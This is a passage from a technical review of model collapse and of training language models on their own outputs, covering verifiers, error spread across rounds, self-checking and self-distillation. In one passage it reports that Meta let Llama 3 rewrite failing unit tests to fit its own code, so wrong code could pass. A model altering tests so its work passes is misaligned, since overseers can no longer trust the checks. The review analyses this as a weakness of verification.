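This measure is always $\pi/2$ for two distributions with nothing in common. The guarantee requires much more human data when error is measured this way. If $n$ is the number of possible outputs and $r$ is the number of human examples per synthetic one, the older analysis suggests that $r$ should grow in proportion to $n$ for the error bound to shrink in proportion to $1/n$. The new analysis requires $r$ to grow slightly faster than $n^{2.5}$. Ignoring constants, 100 possible outputs would require 100 human examples per synthetic one under the old analysis and 100,000 under the new one.

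Marchi and colleagues conclude that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, but their theorem shows only that this amount is sufficient, not that it is necessary. For two equally likely outputs, a temperature of 1 and no training error, the theorem requires more than eight human examples per synthetic one. But at that temperature, $S_\tau(\theta)$ equals $\theta$, so the model converges to the human probabilities for any $r$ above zero, as Turgeman and Tirer found for the Gaussian. The analysis is a good reason to distrust the older guarantee, but it doesn't establish what mixture a developer should use.

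Other work also shows that synthetic data must be limited, but it doesn't give a maximum share that applies to language models in general. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) found that a simple statistical model of language always collapses when trained only on synthetic data, and that the amount of synthetic data added must be chosen carefully to keep the model close to the original distribution.

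### Which assumptions fit training on the web

| Analysis | Real data | Synthetic data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, replacement | First round only, then discarded | Unbiased outputs of the latest model | Error grows in proportion to the rounds |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, accumulation | First round only, kept | Unbiased outputs of all earlier models | Error stays below 1.64 times the first model's |
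| Kazdan and colleagues, fixed budget | First round only, kept but sampled | Outputs of all earlier models, sampled | Error usually levels off, at a higher value |
| Barzilai and Shamir | First round only, kept | Outputs of a smooth family that contains the truth | Error stays small if each batch is large enough |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | A constant share of a growing dataset | A source with a constant mismatch | Error stops falling at a floor |
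| Turgeman and Tirer | Added every round, kept | Unbiased outputs of a Gaussian that keeps improving | Error falls to zero, perhaps very slowly |
| Marchi and colleagues | Added every round, kept | Outputs changed by temperature and training errors | Model stays near a balance if there is enough human data |

Pretraining on the web comes closest to Turgeman and Tirer's assumptions, since nobody can reliably separate all the human text from the rest. Models write between a third and a half of new pages, going by estimates for new websites and articles. That is close to the share at which the rate of improvement in Turgeman and Tirer's analysis starts to slow. Developers also filter crawls and train on only part of them, so the fixed budget is more realistic than unlimited accumulation, although budgets have been growing.

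The least realistic assumption is that synthetic text is an unbiased imitation of human text. Most of it comes from chat models trained to write in a particular way and often sampled at a low temperature. More data won't remove the resulting difference from human text, so the constant mismatch that Dohmatob and colleagues assume seems closer to reality. The synthetic share is uncertain, and the floor is proportional to its square, so the floor would be 1% of $c^2$ if models wrote 10% of English pages and 11% if they wrote 33%. The size of $c^2$ for web text is also unknown. Pages come from many models, the models are improving, and people often edit or select what they publish, all of which could reduce the mismatch.

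All these analyses also assume that the real distribution never changes, but on the web it does. Human text saved from 2020 can preserve rare words and old facts, but it contains nothing about the events of 2026.

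## How false facts spread over repeated rounds of training

The theory of accumulation measures how far a model's probabilities drift from human text. This drift is a poor guide to how many falsehoods the model states, because a false sentence can differ from a true one by a single token. Suppose a 200-token passage contains one date, and over several rounds the model's probability for the right year falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The model now usually writes a wrong year, but its average loss per token on the passage has risen by only $\ln(9)/200 = 0.011$, which raises perplexity by about 1%.

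### Why training does not correct the errors

Training might favour true statements when texts disagree, even though the training loss doesn't measure truth. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. A model that merely reproduced these frequencies would give half the probability to the correct solution and half to the possible wrong ones combined.

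When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59% in a model with 86 million parameters, and no more than half in smaller ones. When all the errors of a type followed one false rule, it got 49%, and it didn't come out ahead at any model size. The correct solution did slightly better against a different false rule, so consistency isn't the only factor. This is a problem for training on model outputs, because a model's mistakes are often consistent. A model that has the wrong year for an event will probably give the same year whenever the subject comes up.

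Repetition in the training data can correct mistakes, but only if the mistakes are independent. Suppose each statement of a fact has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a model learns whichever version appears most often. It will learn the wrong version of 10% of the facts that appear once, at most 2.8% of those that appear three times and at most 0.03% of those that appear eleven times, so repetition does little to protect rare facts.

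Once a model writes the training text for the next round, repeated statements of a fact are no longer independent. A model that has learned a false version can write it eleven times, and the next model is then trained on eleven statements that appear to come from separate sources. If the text in each round states an obscure fact once, with a 10% chance of a new mistake and no corrections, 41% of such facts will be wrong after five rounds.

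### The knowledge-collapse experiment

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, tested factual accuracy over as many as 15 rounds. By "knowledge collapse" they mean that a model's accuracy falls while its writing stays fluent. (Peterson had already used the term for something else, the narrowing of public knowledge as people come to rely on AI.)

The experiment used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B and 8,000 passages of 64 tokens from WikiText-2. In each round, the previous model wrote 64-token continuations of 25%, 50% or 100% of the passages, and any others were left unchanged. The next model trained for half a pass over the resulting data. It then answered 100 questions from each of five MMLU subjects: global facts, world religions, and high-school geography, US history and world history. The prompts listed the possible answers without letters and asked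 for a short answer.

Keisha and colleagues describe three stages. In the first, the model is mostly accurate. In the second, it still answers in the right form and with high confidence, but more of its answers are wrong. In the third, its accuracy is close to chance and its output is incoherent. The second stage came late in the run with 25% synthetic text and around the middle with 50%. With 100%, it came early, and the model went on to the third stage.

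The table tracks one question through the rounds and shows each answer with the probability the model gave it. The question includes a passage about Hernando Cortés and asks what the Spanish wanted in America. The correct choice is "Expanding territories under Spanish control".

| Round | 25% synthetic | 50% synthetic | 100% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Expanding territories (0.999) | Expanding territories (0.999) | Escaping oppression (0.907) |
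| 4 | Expanding territories (0.945) | Escaping oppression (0.928) | "a brutal and brutal spectacle" (0.078) |
| 6 | Escaping oppression (0.936) | Escaping oppression (0.979) | "of the Holy Church of the Holy Cross" (0.013) |
| 10 | Escaping oppression (0.982) | Escaping oppression (0.927) | Gibberish (0.002) |
| 12 | Escaping oppression (0.957) | Escaping oppression (0.928) | Gibberish (0.006) |

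In round 6, the model trained with 25% synthetic text supported its wrong answer with the words "The text explicitly states". One problem with this example is that round 0 is the same untouched model in every column, yet its answers differ. Another is that the question comes with a passage, so the model may have become worse at reading rather than forgotten a fact.

Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On US history with 50% synthetic text, it averaged 72% over ten rounds with short-answer prompts, 58% with ordinary multiple-choice prompts and 41% with prompts that began with worked examples. It reached chance at about round 8 with short-answer prompts, round 7 with multiple-choice prompts and round 6 with worked examples. The model had the same parameters for every prompt, so some of the decline must come from trouble handling the format rather than lost knowledge. However,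 the paper's significance test is inconsistent with these averages, which imply about 18 times as much variation between formats as its table reports.

As a remedy, Keisha and colleagues tried training only on passages about world religions and testing on that subject. Accuracy fell by 0.00054 per round, compared with 0.00837 for general WikiText passages. Over 15 rounds, these rates amount to losses of 0.8 and 12.6 percentage points.

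The size of this benefit is uncertain. With 100 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, and 0.8 points is less than one question. The statistical test has 32 data points, which suggests one chain of models for each kind of text, followed through 16 rounds. The researchers also tried the remedy on only one subject. They say they built the religious corpus from the 100 best-matching segments of about 64 tokens each. To fill 8,000 passages, each segment would have to appear about 80 times. A model may drift less on such repetitive text whatever its subject. Training on 100 random segments repeated just as often would show whether the subject matters.

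The main experiment has weaknesses too. It covers one small model and has no comparison chain trained only on real passages, so repeated fine-tuning of a chat model on encyclopedia fragments could account for some of the decline. The definition of the synthetic share is also inconsistent. In the main text it is the synthetic part of the data, but in one appendix passage it is the real part, which would make "25%" mean 75% synthetic text. The results fit the main text better, since a model trained only on real passages would be unlikely to end up producing gibberish.

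More fundamentally, Keisha and colleagues did not check whether the generated passages contained the errors that later appeared in the answers. Most of the passages were unrelated to the test questions. The experiment is reasonable evidence that accuracy can fall before fluency does, but it doesn't show a false statement passing from one model to the next.

### Tests on other models

In an earlier study, *Regurgitative Training*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2024) tested only a single round of training on model-written data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 5,000 German sentences paired with English translations by people, GPT-3.5 itself, GPT-4 or Llama 2, and scored the results by word overlap with human translations. Human translations helped most and GPT-4's helped slightly, while Llama 2's, which were clearly the worst, lowered the score. GPT-3.5's own translations made no significant difference,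 and using 20 times as many didn't help. In a second test, small models that answered questions about a supplied text also did worse when trained on model-written answers than on human ones.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to errors and a narrower vocabulary. But there is a limit to the errors a student can inherit in one round, since a student that copied its teacher perfectly would be wrong exactly as often as the teacher. Knowledge mismatch can make a real student worse than that, also in a single round. Errors keep growing only if each new model adds some of its own. Kang and colleagues found that rewritten web pages do no harm in pretraining, but they limit this finding to one round.

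In *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters over several rounds to answer 5,000 medical research questions, each with a supplied source text. They included the comparison that Keisha and colleagues lacked. One chain of models learned from human answers in every round. The other learned from human answers in the first round and from the previous model's answers in the next three.

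When the larger model was fine-tuned on model-written answers, the share of disease and chemical names in its answers that also appeared in the source fell by 24 percentage points, whereas it rose by 9 points with human-written answers. Average answer length rose from 42 to 60 words with model-written answers and fell from 43 to 38 with human-written ones. Repeated fine-tuning alone therefore can't explain the change. However, a name that is missing from the source isn't necessarily wrong, and nobody with medical expertise checked the answers. The models also always chose the most probable next token, subject to penalties for repetition, which probably made the decline faster than it would be with ordinary sampling.

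He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, found a different failure, in which models increasingly missed real disease. They trained a system based on Llama 2 to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays. Each model after the first started from the original parameters and was trained on the real images paired with its predecessor's reports. After four rounds, detection of critical findings had fallen from 80% to 8%, and the rate of reports that declared no acute findings despite serious disease had risen from 13.3% to 40.3%. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%.

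So the reports became more misleading mainly because they left things out. "No acute findings" is a common phrase in X-ray reports, and a model that falls back on common phrases will use it for sick patients too. This is another case of losing rare content, but here the loss produces a false statement about a particular person.

However, the figures for collapsed lungs contradict each other. Detection fell from 82% to 30% in one analysis, but in another the share of images reported as showing the condition rose from 34% to 95%. If the second analysis is right, the system invented collapsed lungs in most patients, which is hard to reconcile with a stable rate of invention.

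The same researchers repeatedly trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 eye-clinic notes. Terms for types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent, while the total vocabulary more than tripled as irrelevant words appeared. Qwen3-8B is larger than the other language models, but the researchers counted terms rather than checking facts. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) also reports diversity and perplexity over repeated fine-tuning of a 125-million-parameter model, but these measures indicate little about whether the model's facts are correct.

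### Following individual false statements

The best evidence that a model learns its own mistakes comes from within a single training run. During reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own text, so its errors have many chances to feed back into it. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tracked specific false statements through this process in six open models with up to 30 billion parameters.

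The models reasoned in writing before answering factual questions, and the reward depended only on the final answer. In one illustration, a model places Mount Everest in Arizona, corrects itself and then answers correctly. The reward reinforces the whole response, including the sentence about Arizona. GPT-4.1-mini, which checked the models' reasoning, flagged between 25% and 55% of the sentences as containing a false claim.

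Atmakuru and Goyal made each false claim one of four options in a multiple-choice question. After training on a response that contained the claim, the models chose it 4.83 percentage points more often on average, compared with 0.17 points for false claims about questions outside the training set. The effect was almost the same for claims that the model had gone on to retract. It also lasted through a second pass over the data, and a common penalty for drifting from the original model reduced it by only about half a point.

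False claims stuck best when they came from hard questions. A likely reason is that the training algorithm compares responses to the same question with one another. If a share $p$ of them is correct, each correct response gets a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The weight is 2.65 when one response out of eight is correct and 0.38 when seven are. In maths, this directs training towards problems the model has only just begun to solve. With facts, a rare correct answer may be a lucky guess surrounded by false statements, which get the same large weight.

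The models also became an average of 7.23 points less likely to choose "None of the above" when it replaced one of the other options. A model that picks a claim from a list might not state it unprompted, but the claims also became more probable as text. Selecting responses by their final answer, as DeepSeek did for R1's training data, could pass such claims on to another model, though Atmakuru and Goyal did not test this.

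### True statements that become outdated

A perfect copy of a true statement becomes false when the world changes. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, treats this separately from copying errors. Let $q_t$ be the share of facts that the model in round $t$ has right. The next model learns a fact from fresh human text with probability $\phi$. Otherwise it can learn it from the previous model's text, which passes a fact on with probability $\sigma$, and a share $u$ of facts changes each round. Then

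$$q_{t+1} = \phi + (1-\phi)\,\sigma\,(1-u)\,q_t$$

Suppose fresh text supplies 20% of the facts and copying preserves 90%. If the facts never change, the models eventually level off at 71% of facts correct. If 5% of facts change each round, they level off at 63%, and Le's companion formula gives about 8% outdated answers. The remaining facts are missing.

Le tested this on OPT-125m with 2,000 fictional facts that changed at a set rate. When the facts changed faster, the models were less accurate and gave more outdated answers. The formulas, using values of $\phi$ and $\sigma$ measured when no facts changed, predicted both results to within 0.03 on average for all but the most common facts.

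Models that started from their predecessor's parameters retained more facts in the unchanging world, but gave more outdated answers in the changing one. Keeping all the old training data probably involves a similar trade-off, because if a fact changes in round 10, the nine earlier batches still contain the old value.

Fresh text also depends on people continuing to find things out. In Le's theory, people can either ask the model for free or pay to learn for themselves, and they rely on the model until both options are equally worthwhile. The model is therefore less reliable when learning for oneself is expensive.

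### An analogy from image models

Image models provide a simple example of how invented content can multiply. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. Each training picture contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, but about 5% of the model's own pictures contained the same shape twice. When they trained new models on these outputs, the share of pictures with repeated shapes grew exponentially over successive rounds.

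Aithal and colleagues slowed the growth in the share of impossible pictures by discarding any picture that kept changing unusually late in the noise-removal process. This filter removed 95% of the impossible pictures and kept 95% of the others. If 5% of the pictures were impossible, filtering once would cut that share to about 0.3%.

The comparison with language models is loose. Anyone who knows the rule can see that a picture with two squares is impossible, but a wrong year looks like any other year. A language model can also give the same false answer very consistently, as Gemma did about Cortés, so a test for instability might miss it.

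### What studies of deployed models measure

Direct evidence that false facts spread between commercial models would require tracing a false statement from one released model, through published text, into the answers of a later one. Generated text does reach later models' training data, since DeepSeek found OpenAI models' answers among the web pages it had used for pretraining. Other studies have measured how errors persist when deployed models read generated text without being retrained.

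*HalluHard* (2026) counted how many of the incorrect references in a model's first reply were repeated later in the same conversation. GPT-5 repeated 16 of its 299 incorrect references (5%), and GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (20%). With extended reasoning, the shares were 9% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for GPT-5.2.

*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes 500 chains in which GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B revised one another's text. Each hand-over lowered the study's hallucination score by 0.072 on average, but factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. The later models apparently removed some unsupported claims but introduced errors into some true ones.

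Repeated rewriting can similarly lose detail. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased medical notes five times without being retrained, each time working from the latest version of the notes. The rewritten notes remained just as useful for training a program to predict whether patients would return to hospital, but became gradually less useful for assigning diagnosis codes, which depends on small clinical details.

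## When a model's own outputs improve it

In 2024 Meta tried to improve the coding of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, by training it on code the model had written. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that this didn't help and could even make the model worse. Unselected samples give a model no new information, so Meta ran the code and used the results to improve the model.

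Llama 3 wrote programming problems inspired by existing code snippets and solved them. A parser and a linter, programs that look for mistakes in source code, checked each solution. The model also wrote unit tests, short programs that check whether the code does what it should, and Meta ran the solution against them. When a check failed, the model received the error message and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. Meta fine-tuned the model on the dialogues that passed every check and repeated the process over several rounds.

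Running a program produces new information, because the model's probabilities don't determine the result. But the model also wrote the tests, and Meta let it change a failing test to fit the code. If the model misread a problem, its incorrect code could pass tests that contained the same mistake. Meta says its checks only approximate correctness.

Running code is a poor test of an explanation or documentation. For these, Meta started with existing code, had Llama 3 document it, and then had the model rebuild the code from the documentation alone. Llama 3 compared the result with the original code, which served as the outside information, and Meta kept the highest-scoring examples. This produced about 1.2 million dialogues.

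### What an imperfect verifier adds

A verifier can make mistakes and still be useful. Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's responses is correct, and that the verifier passes correct responses at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. A share $pt$ of all responses is then correct and passes, and a share $(1-p)f$ is wrong and passes. Among the responses that the developer keeps, the share of correct ones is

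$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

With $p = 0.3$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the verifier passes 270 correct and 70 wrong responses out of every 1,000. The kept set is 79% correct, up from 30% before selection. Selection multiplies the odds of a correct response by $t/f$, which is 9 here, so it helps only if $t$ is greater than $f$. If they are equal, the verifier discards responses at random, and if $t$ is smaller, it makes the data worse.

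Hard problems need a much stricter verifier. If only 1% of the responses are correct, 92% of those the same verifier accepts are wrong. For 90% of the accepted responses to be correct, $f$ would have to fall to 0.001.

The formula measures only how clean the kept set is, and a cleaner set can be less useful. Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to judge other coding responses for correctness and style, and kept only those that passed on both. Benchmark scores fell at first, mainly because the filtering removed too many of the difficult prompts. Meta then revised responses to the hardest prompts until the responses passed.

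### Errors the verifier cannot see

If a second round had the same $t$ and $f$, it would raise the share of correct responses from 79% to 97%, and a third would raise it to 99.7%. In practice the gains are much smaller, because $f$ is an average over different kinds of errors and the first round mostly removes the ones that are easy to catch.

Suppose that the 700 wrong responses in the example consist of 622 obvious errors, which the verifier always rejects, and 78 hidden ones, which it passes 90% of the time, the same rate as correct responses. The average $f$ is still 0.1, and the first round again keeps 270 correct and 70 wrong responses, but now all 70 wrong ones are hidden errors. If the next model reproduces the kept set exactly, hidden errors make up 21% of its responses, up from 8%. The verifier passes its right and wrong responses at the same rate, so accuracy stays at 79% in every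 later round.

Accuracy can also fall. If the verifier passes hidden errors every time but correct responses only 90% of the time, each further round multiplies the odds of a correct response by 0.9. After ten more rounds, accuracy falls to 57%. A developer who looked only at the verifier's pass rate would see it rise throughout.

A later round can still help if the verifier improves, because better tests or a new reward model can expose some of these errors.

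### How good the verifier has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when a student can learn the right rule from data that still contains errors. They studied points from two overlapping Gaussian clouds. A generator labels each point with the cloud it came from, sometimes wrongly, and a verifier decides which labelled points to keep. The student is a linear classifier, so it has to separate the clouds with a single flat boundary. In the symbols used above, and with unlimited data, the student matches the best possible classifier if

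$$1 - p < \frac{1}{1 + f/t}$$

and gets everything backwards if the generator's error rate, $1-p$, is above this limit. The condition is the same as $pt > (1-p)f$, which means that most of the kept labels are correct. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the generator has to be right only a little more than 10% of the time.

This is far more optimistic than the 79% in the earlier example because the student has to fit one boundary to all the points and can't memorise individual labels. The majority of labels determines where the boundary goes. A language model that reproduced its training responses in proportion to their frequency would repeat the errors at the same rate as they appeared in the training data. Real models are somewhere in between, since they memorise some things and generalise about others.

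Feng and colleagues then tried a less idealised task, in which a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, predicts the eigenvalues of a 5×5 matrix. (Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space.) After they trained this generator on 200,000 examples, its first choice was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. At least one of its 50 leading candidates was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but the generator often failed to pick it out. When it chose from the 50 by its own probabilities, it was right only 19.2% of the time.

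New models trained on up to 10 million unverified answers, 50 times the original amount of data, did worse than the generator. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. Feng and colleagues also tested verifiers that passed every good answer and a fixed share of the bad ones. The new model overtook the generator when the limit in the formula was about 0.65, which means the verifier passed 54% of the bad answers. By the earlier formula, only 32% of the kept answers would be correct. The theory predicted that the new model would overtake the generator when the limit equaled the generator's error rate, about 0.8, so the new model could improve with a worse verifier than predicted.

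In their last experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 news articles with human summaries, had it summarise all the articles, and trained new models on selections of its summaries. Selecting the summaries that shared the most words with the human ones worked best. Training on the top eighth by this measure gave a better model than training on all the human summaries. However, the models were also scored by word overlap, and this selection method requires already having the human summaries.

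More surprisingly, the generator was a better selector than a fine-tuned Llama 3 model that wrote better summaries. Each model selected the summaries that were most predictable to it. Training on the generator's selections produced a model better than the generator, while training on Llama 3's selections worked about as well as training on random ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model selects examples that are easy for it to learn, and that Llama 3's selections correlated less well with the quality of Llama 2's summaries. They also point out that most of the articles were new to the generator, so this wasn't pure self-improvement. Developers are better off estimating $t$ and $f$ on a sample before training than assuming that a stronger model is a better verifier.

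### A small amount of weak outside data

Even a perfect verifier can't help with a prompt that the model never answers correctly. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, consider what happens if the developer sends such prompts to an outside source that is usually wrong. In each round of their method, the model writes $k$ responses to every prompt and a verifier picks out the correct ones. The outside source answers the prompts that have no correct response, but the developer isn't told which of its answers are right. The next model then trains on all the data collected so far.

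If the source is right on at least a share $\beta$ of the prompts it receives, and the developer gives its answers a total weight of $\alpha$ in each round, the model's accuracy on these prompts reaches $1-\varepsilon$ with high probability after

$$T \ge \frac{\log(2/\varepsilon)}{\beta} + \frac{2\alpha}{\beta\varepsilon} + 1$$

rounds, provided that $k$ is large enough. Suppose there are 7,000 prompts, the source is right 10% of the time, and the target is 95% accuracy. With $\alpha = \varepsilon$, 58 rounds are enough, with 170 samples per prompt in each round.

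The proof works because each prompt needs only one good answer from the source. The next model gives that answer some probability, so it is likely to appear among the $k$ samples, where the verifier finds it. From then on, the model generates correct responses to that prompt itself. As fewer prompts remain unsolved, each remaining prompt gets a larger share of the fixed weight, so a new good answer can outweigh the bad ones from earlier rounds.

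The theorem depends on generous assumptions. It requires a verifier that never errs, a model that reproduces its training data exactly, and a source that answers a share $\beta$ of the remaining prompts correctly, even when only the hardest are left. Amin and colleagues concede that people who could answer the easiest tenth of a set of coding problems would probably do much worse on the rest. They hope an improving model would help, for example by giving people nearly correct solutions to fix. The guarantee also covers only the training prompts, so it doesn't show that the model would answer new ones correctly.

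They tested the method on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using the GSM8K maths problems and MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. The table gives accuracy on new problems, measured after five rounds for the methods that use model-written solutions.

| Training data | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Human solutions, one round | 36.9% | 25.8% |
| Own solutions, unfiltered | 15.3% | 19.4% |
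| Own correct solutions | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Own correct solutions, weak data on failed problems | 44.6% | 32.8% |
| Own correct solutions, weak data on random problems | 42.0% | 33.4% |

On GSM8K, weak data added 7.5 points to filtering alone. On MBPP, which has only 374 training problems, it made little difference.

The "outside" source in this experiment was the original Gemma 2 model, limited to 56,000 samples per round. If 1,000 maths problems remained unsolved, it made 56 attempts at each, compared with eight if all 7,000 did. The researchers used the known answers to keep any correct solutions. The experiment therefore shows that making more attempts at hard problems helps, but the new information still comes from the answer key. When the researchers mixed the source's correct solutions with an equal number of wrong ones, the student's accuracy on GSM8K was 43.8%, so it tolerated a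 good deal of error.

Correct answers from outside can also fail to help if the learner can't distinguish them from a model's. In *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026), each new label is either the true one or the previous model's, and the learner isn't told which. Even for the simple task of finding a cut-off point on a line, repeatedly choosing the rule that best fits all the data can stop making progress once models supply more than half of the new labels. The paper constructs two other algorithms that keep improving at any level of contamination, but it doesn't account for how much computation they need.

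### Selection by preference

People select model outputs whenever they publish the ones they like. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and the JourneyDB dataset contains only pictures that users chose to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed what happens when each new model trains on outputs selected this way.

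They give every output $x$ a reward $r(x)$ and assume that people choose among $K$ candidates with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. If $K$ is very large and the next model learns the chosen outputs perfectly, its probabilities are

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left[e^{r}\right]}$$

Suppose a model produces two styles equally often and their rewards differ by 1, so someone comparing one of each picks the higher-reward style 73% of the time. The odds that the model produces that style grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, in every round. After five rounds, it makes up 99.3% of the output.

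Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any $K$ of at least 2, the average reward rises to its maximum and the variance of the reward falls to zero. For very large $K$, $t$ rounds are equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of weight $1/t$ for departing from the original model. The process ends with the highest-reward outputs that the first model could already produce, so the model can't develop a better style this way.

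Adding real data in every round limits the drift. If there are $\lambda$ selected outputs for each real example, and $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, the KL divergence from the real distribution never exceeds $-\log(1 - \lambda(K-1))$. With four candidates ($K = 4$), as in Midjourney, the guarantee applies only if real pictures outnumber selected ones by more than three to one. The average reward still ends up higher than in the real data.

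The experiments used toy data and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, a model generated 50,000 pictures and trained on 2,500 of them. When the reward was an image classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes replaced all the other classes over ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it predicted, the class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Mixing in real photographs kept the proportions about equal.

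Two later papers question the assumption that the people selecting a model's outputs share one fixed, well-meaning preference. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data doesn't protect the model if some of those people are hostile. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) allows people's preferences to change in response to what the model shows them, which adds the risk that those preferences drift. It includes a test with GPT-2 and news articles.

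### Why self-checking works better for maths than for facts

Most of the verifiers so far have had something the model lacked. A developer can also ask the model to check its own responses, which works if judging a response is easier than writing one. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this checking helps with the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the responses the model keeps after checking minus the accuracy of all its responses. In the example with $p = 0.3$, the gap would be 49 points.

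One study sampled 128 responses per question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, had each model judge its own responses, and measured the gain from selecting responses by those judgements. The smallest models gained nothing on maths problems, even though some of their answers were right. Larger models usually gained, and with some ways of asking for a judgement, the share of the possible improvement they achieved grew steadily with pretraining compute. The gain was larger when a stronger model judged the responses and smaller when a stronger model wrote them, since its mistakes were harder to spot.

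The table covers two other tasks for Qwen2 models: answering factual questions from Natural Questions and solving four-by-four sudoku puzzles.

| Model | Facts: accuracy | Facts: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen2 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen2 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

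Checking a finished sudoku takes only a few comparisons, while solving one may take a search. The 72B model nearly tripled its accuracy by exploiting this difference, but smaller models evidently couldn't even check solutions reliably.

A model can't check a fact by calculation, as it can an answer in maths or code. If it remembers the wrong year for a battle, it will rely on the same memory when it checks its answer, so it will miss most of its factual errors. Maths and code also allow checks that don't depend on the model, such as comparing its answer with an answer key or running a program to see its output. A developer can check facts by looking them up, but then the new information comes from the documents.

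*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that models can recognise facts before they can recall them. The researchers taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. Every model learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one first, sometimes while it could hardly ever produce the answer itself. Recognition also survived later training on unrelated facts better than recall did. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real data. They could neither recall nor recognise old lottery numbers, did both well for recent share prices, and recognised some facts between these extremes better than they recalled them.

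This qualifies the result of Song and colleagues but doesn't overturn it. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, whereas in self-training the model has to write them. Suppose that it writes the right answer to a question 1% of the time and, when checking, accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Although it distinguishes right from wrong fairly well, only about 3% of the answers it keeps will be right. The model is probably also worse at rejecting its own mistakes than someone else's.

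Models are even worse at verifying updated facts. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to an invented fact and continued training, the models gave the new answer to open questions but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to verify them, presumably because the training data did not include any statement that the old answer was no longer true. A developer who used such a model to clean a dataset would keep the outdated statements.

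When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen1.5 models on the models' own approved maths solutions, the gap closed almost completely within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. Some of the first round's gain came from models learning to put the answer in the required format.

### A copy of the model with a hint

On-policy self-distillation, which became popular in 2026, is the method that Zhang, Peng and colleagues examined for its effect on confidence. The teacher is a copy of the student that also sees a hint $z$, such as a correct solution. For a prompt $x$ and the student's own response $y$, the student learns to match the copy's probabilities for each token. In the notation of *VASPO* (2026), slightly simplified, the loss is

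$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} D\big(p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $L$ is the length of the response, $\bar\theta$ stands for the copy's parameters, which the training step doesn't change, and $D$ is a measure of difference such as the KL divergence. The rationalization step in STaR used hints too, but there the model wrote the reasoning after seeing the answer. Here the student writes without help, and the hint affects only the feedback.

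*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) attributes the method's popularity to the usual advantages of on-policy distillation and to its own advantage of needing no extra parameters for the teacher.

The hint supplies the new information, so its source matters. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists several kinds of hint that researchers have tried, including error feedback, the model's own earlier attempts and an instruction to be concise. Some researchers use the answer that most of the model's samples agree on, which requires no outside supervision. Such a hint can make the model more consistent, but if most of the samples contain the same mistake, the teacher will make it too.

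Cursor used a version of the method for its coding model Composer 2.5. In Lambert's simplified description, the model reviews its own coding runs using a prompt that lists common bugs, and its comments are used as hints in training. Cursor combined this with other training signals, including whether the code was correct.

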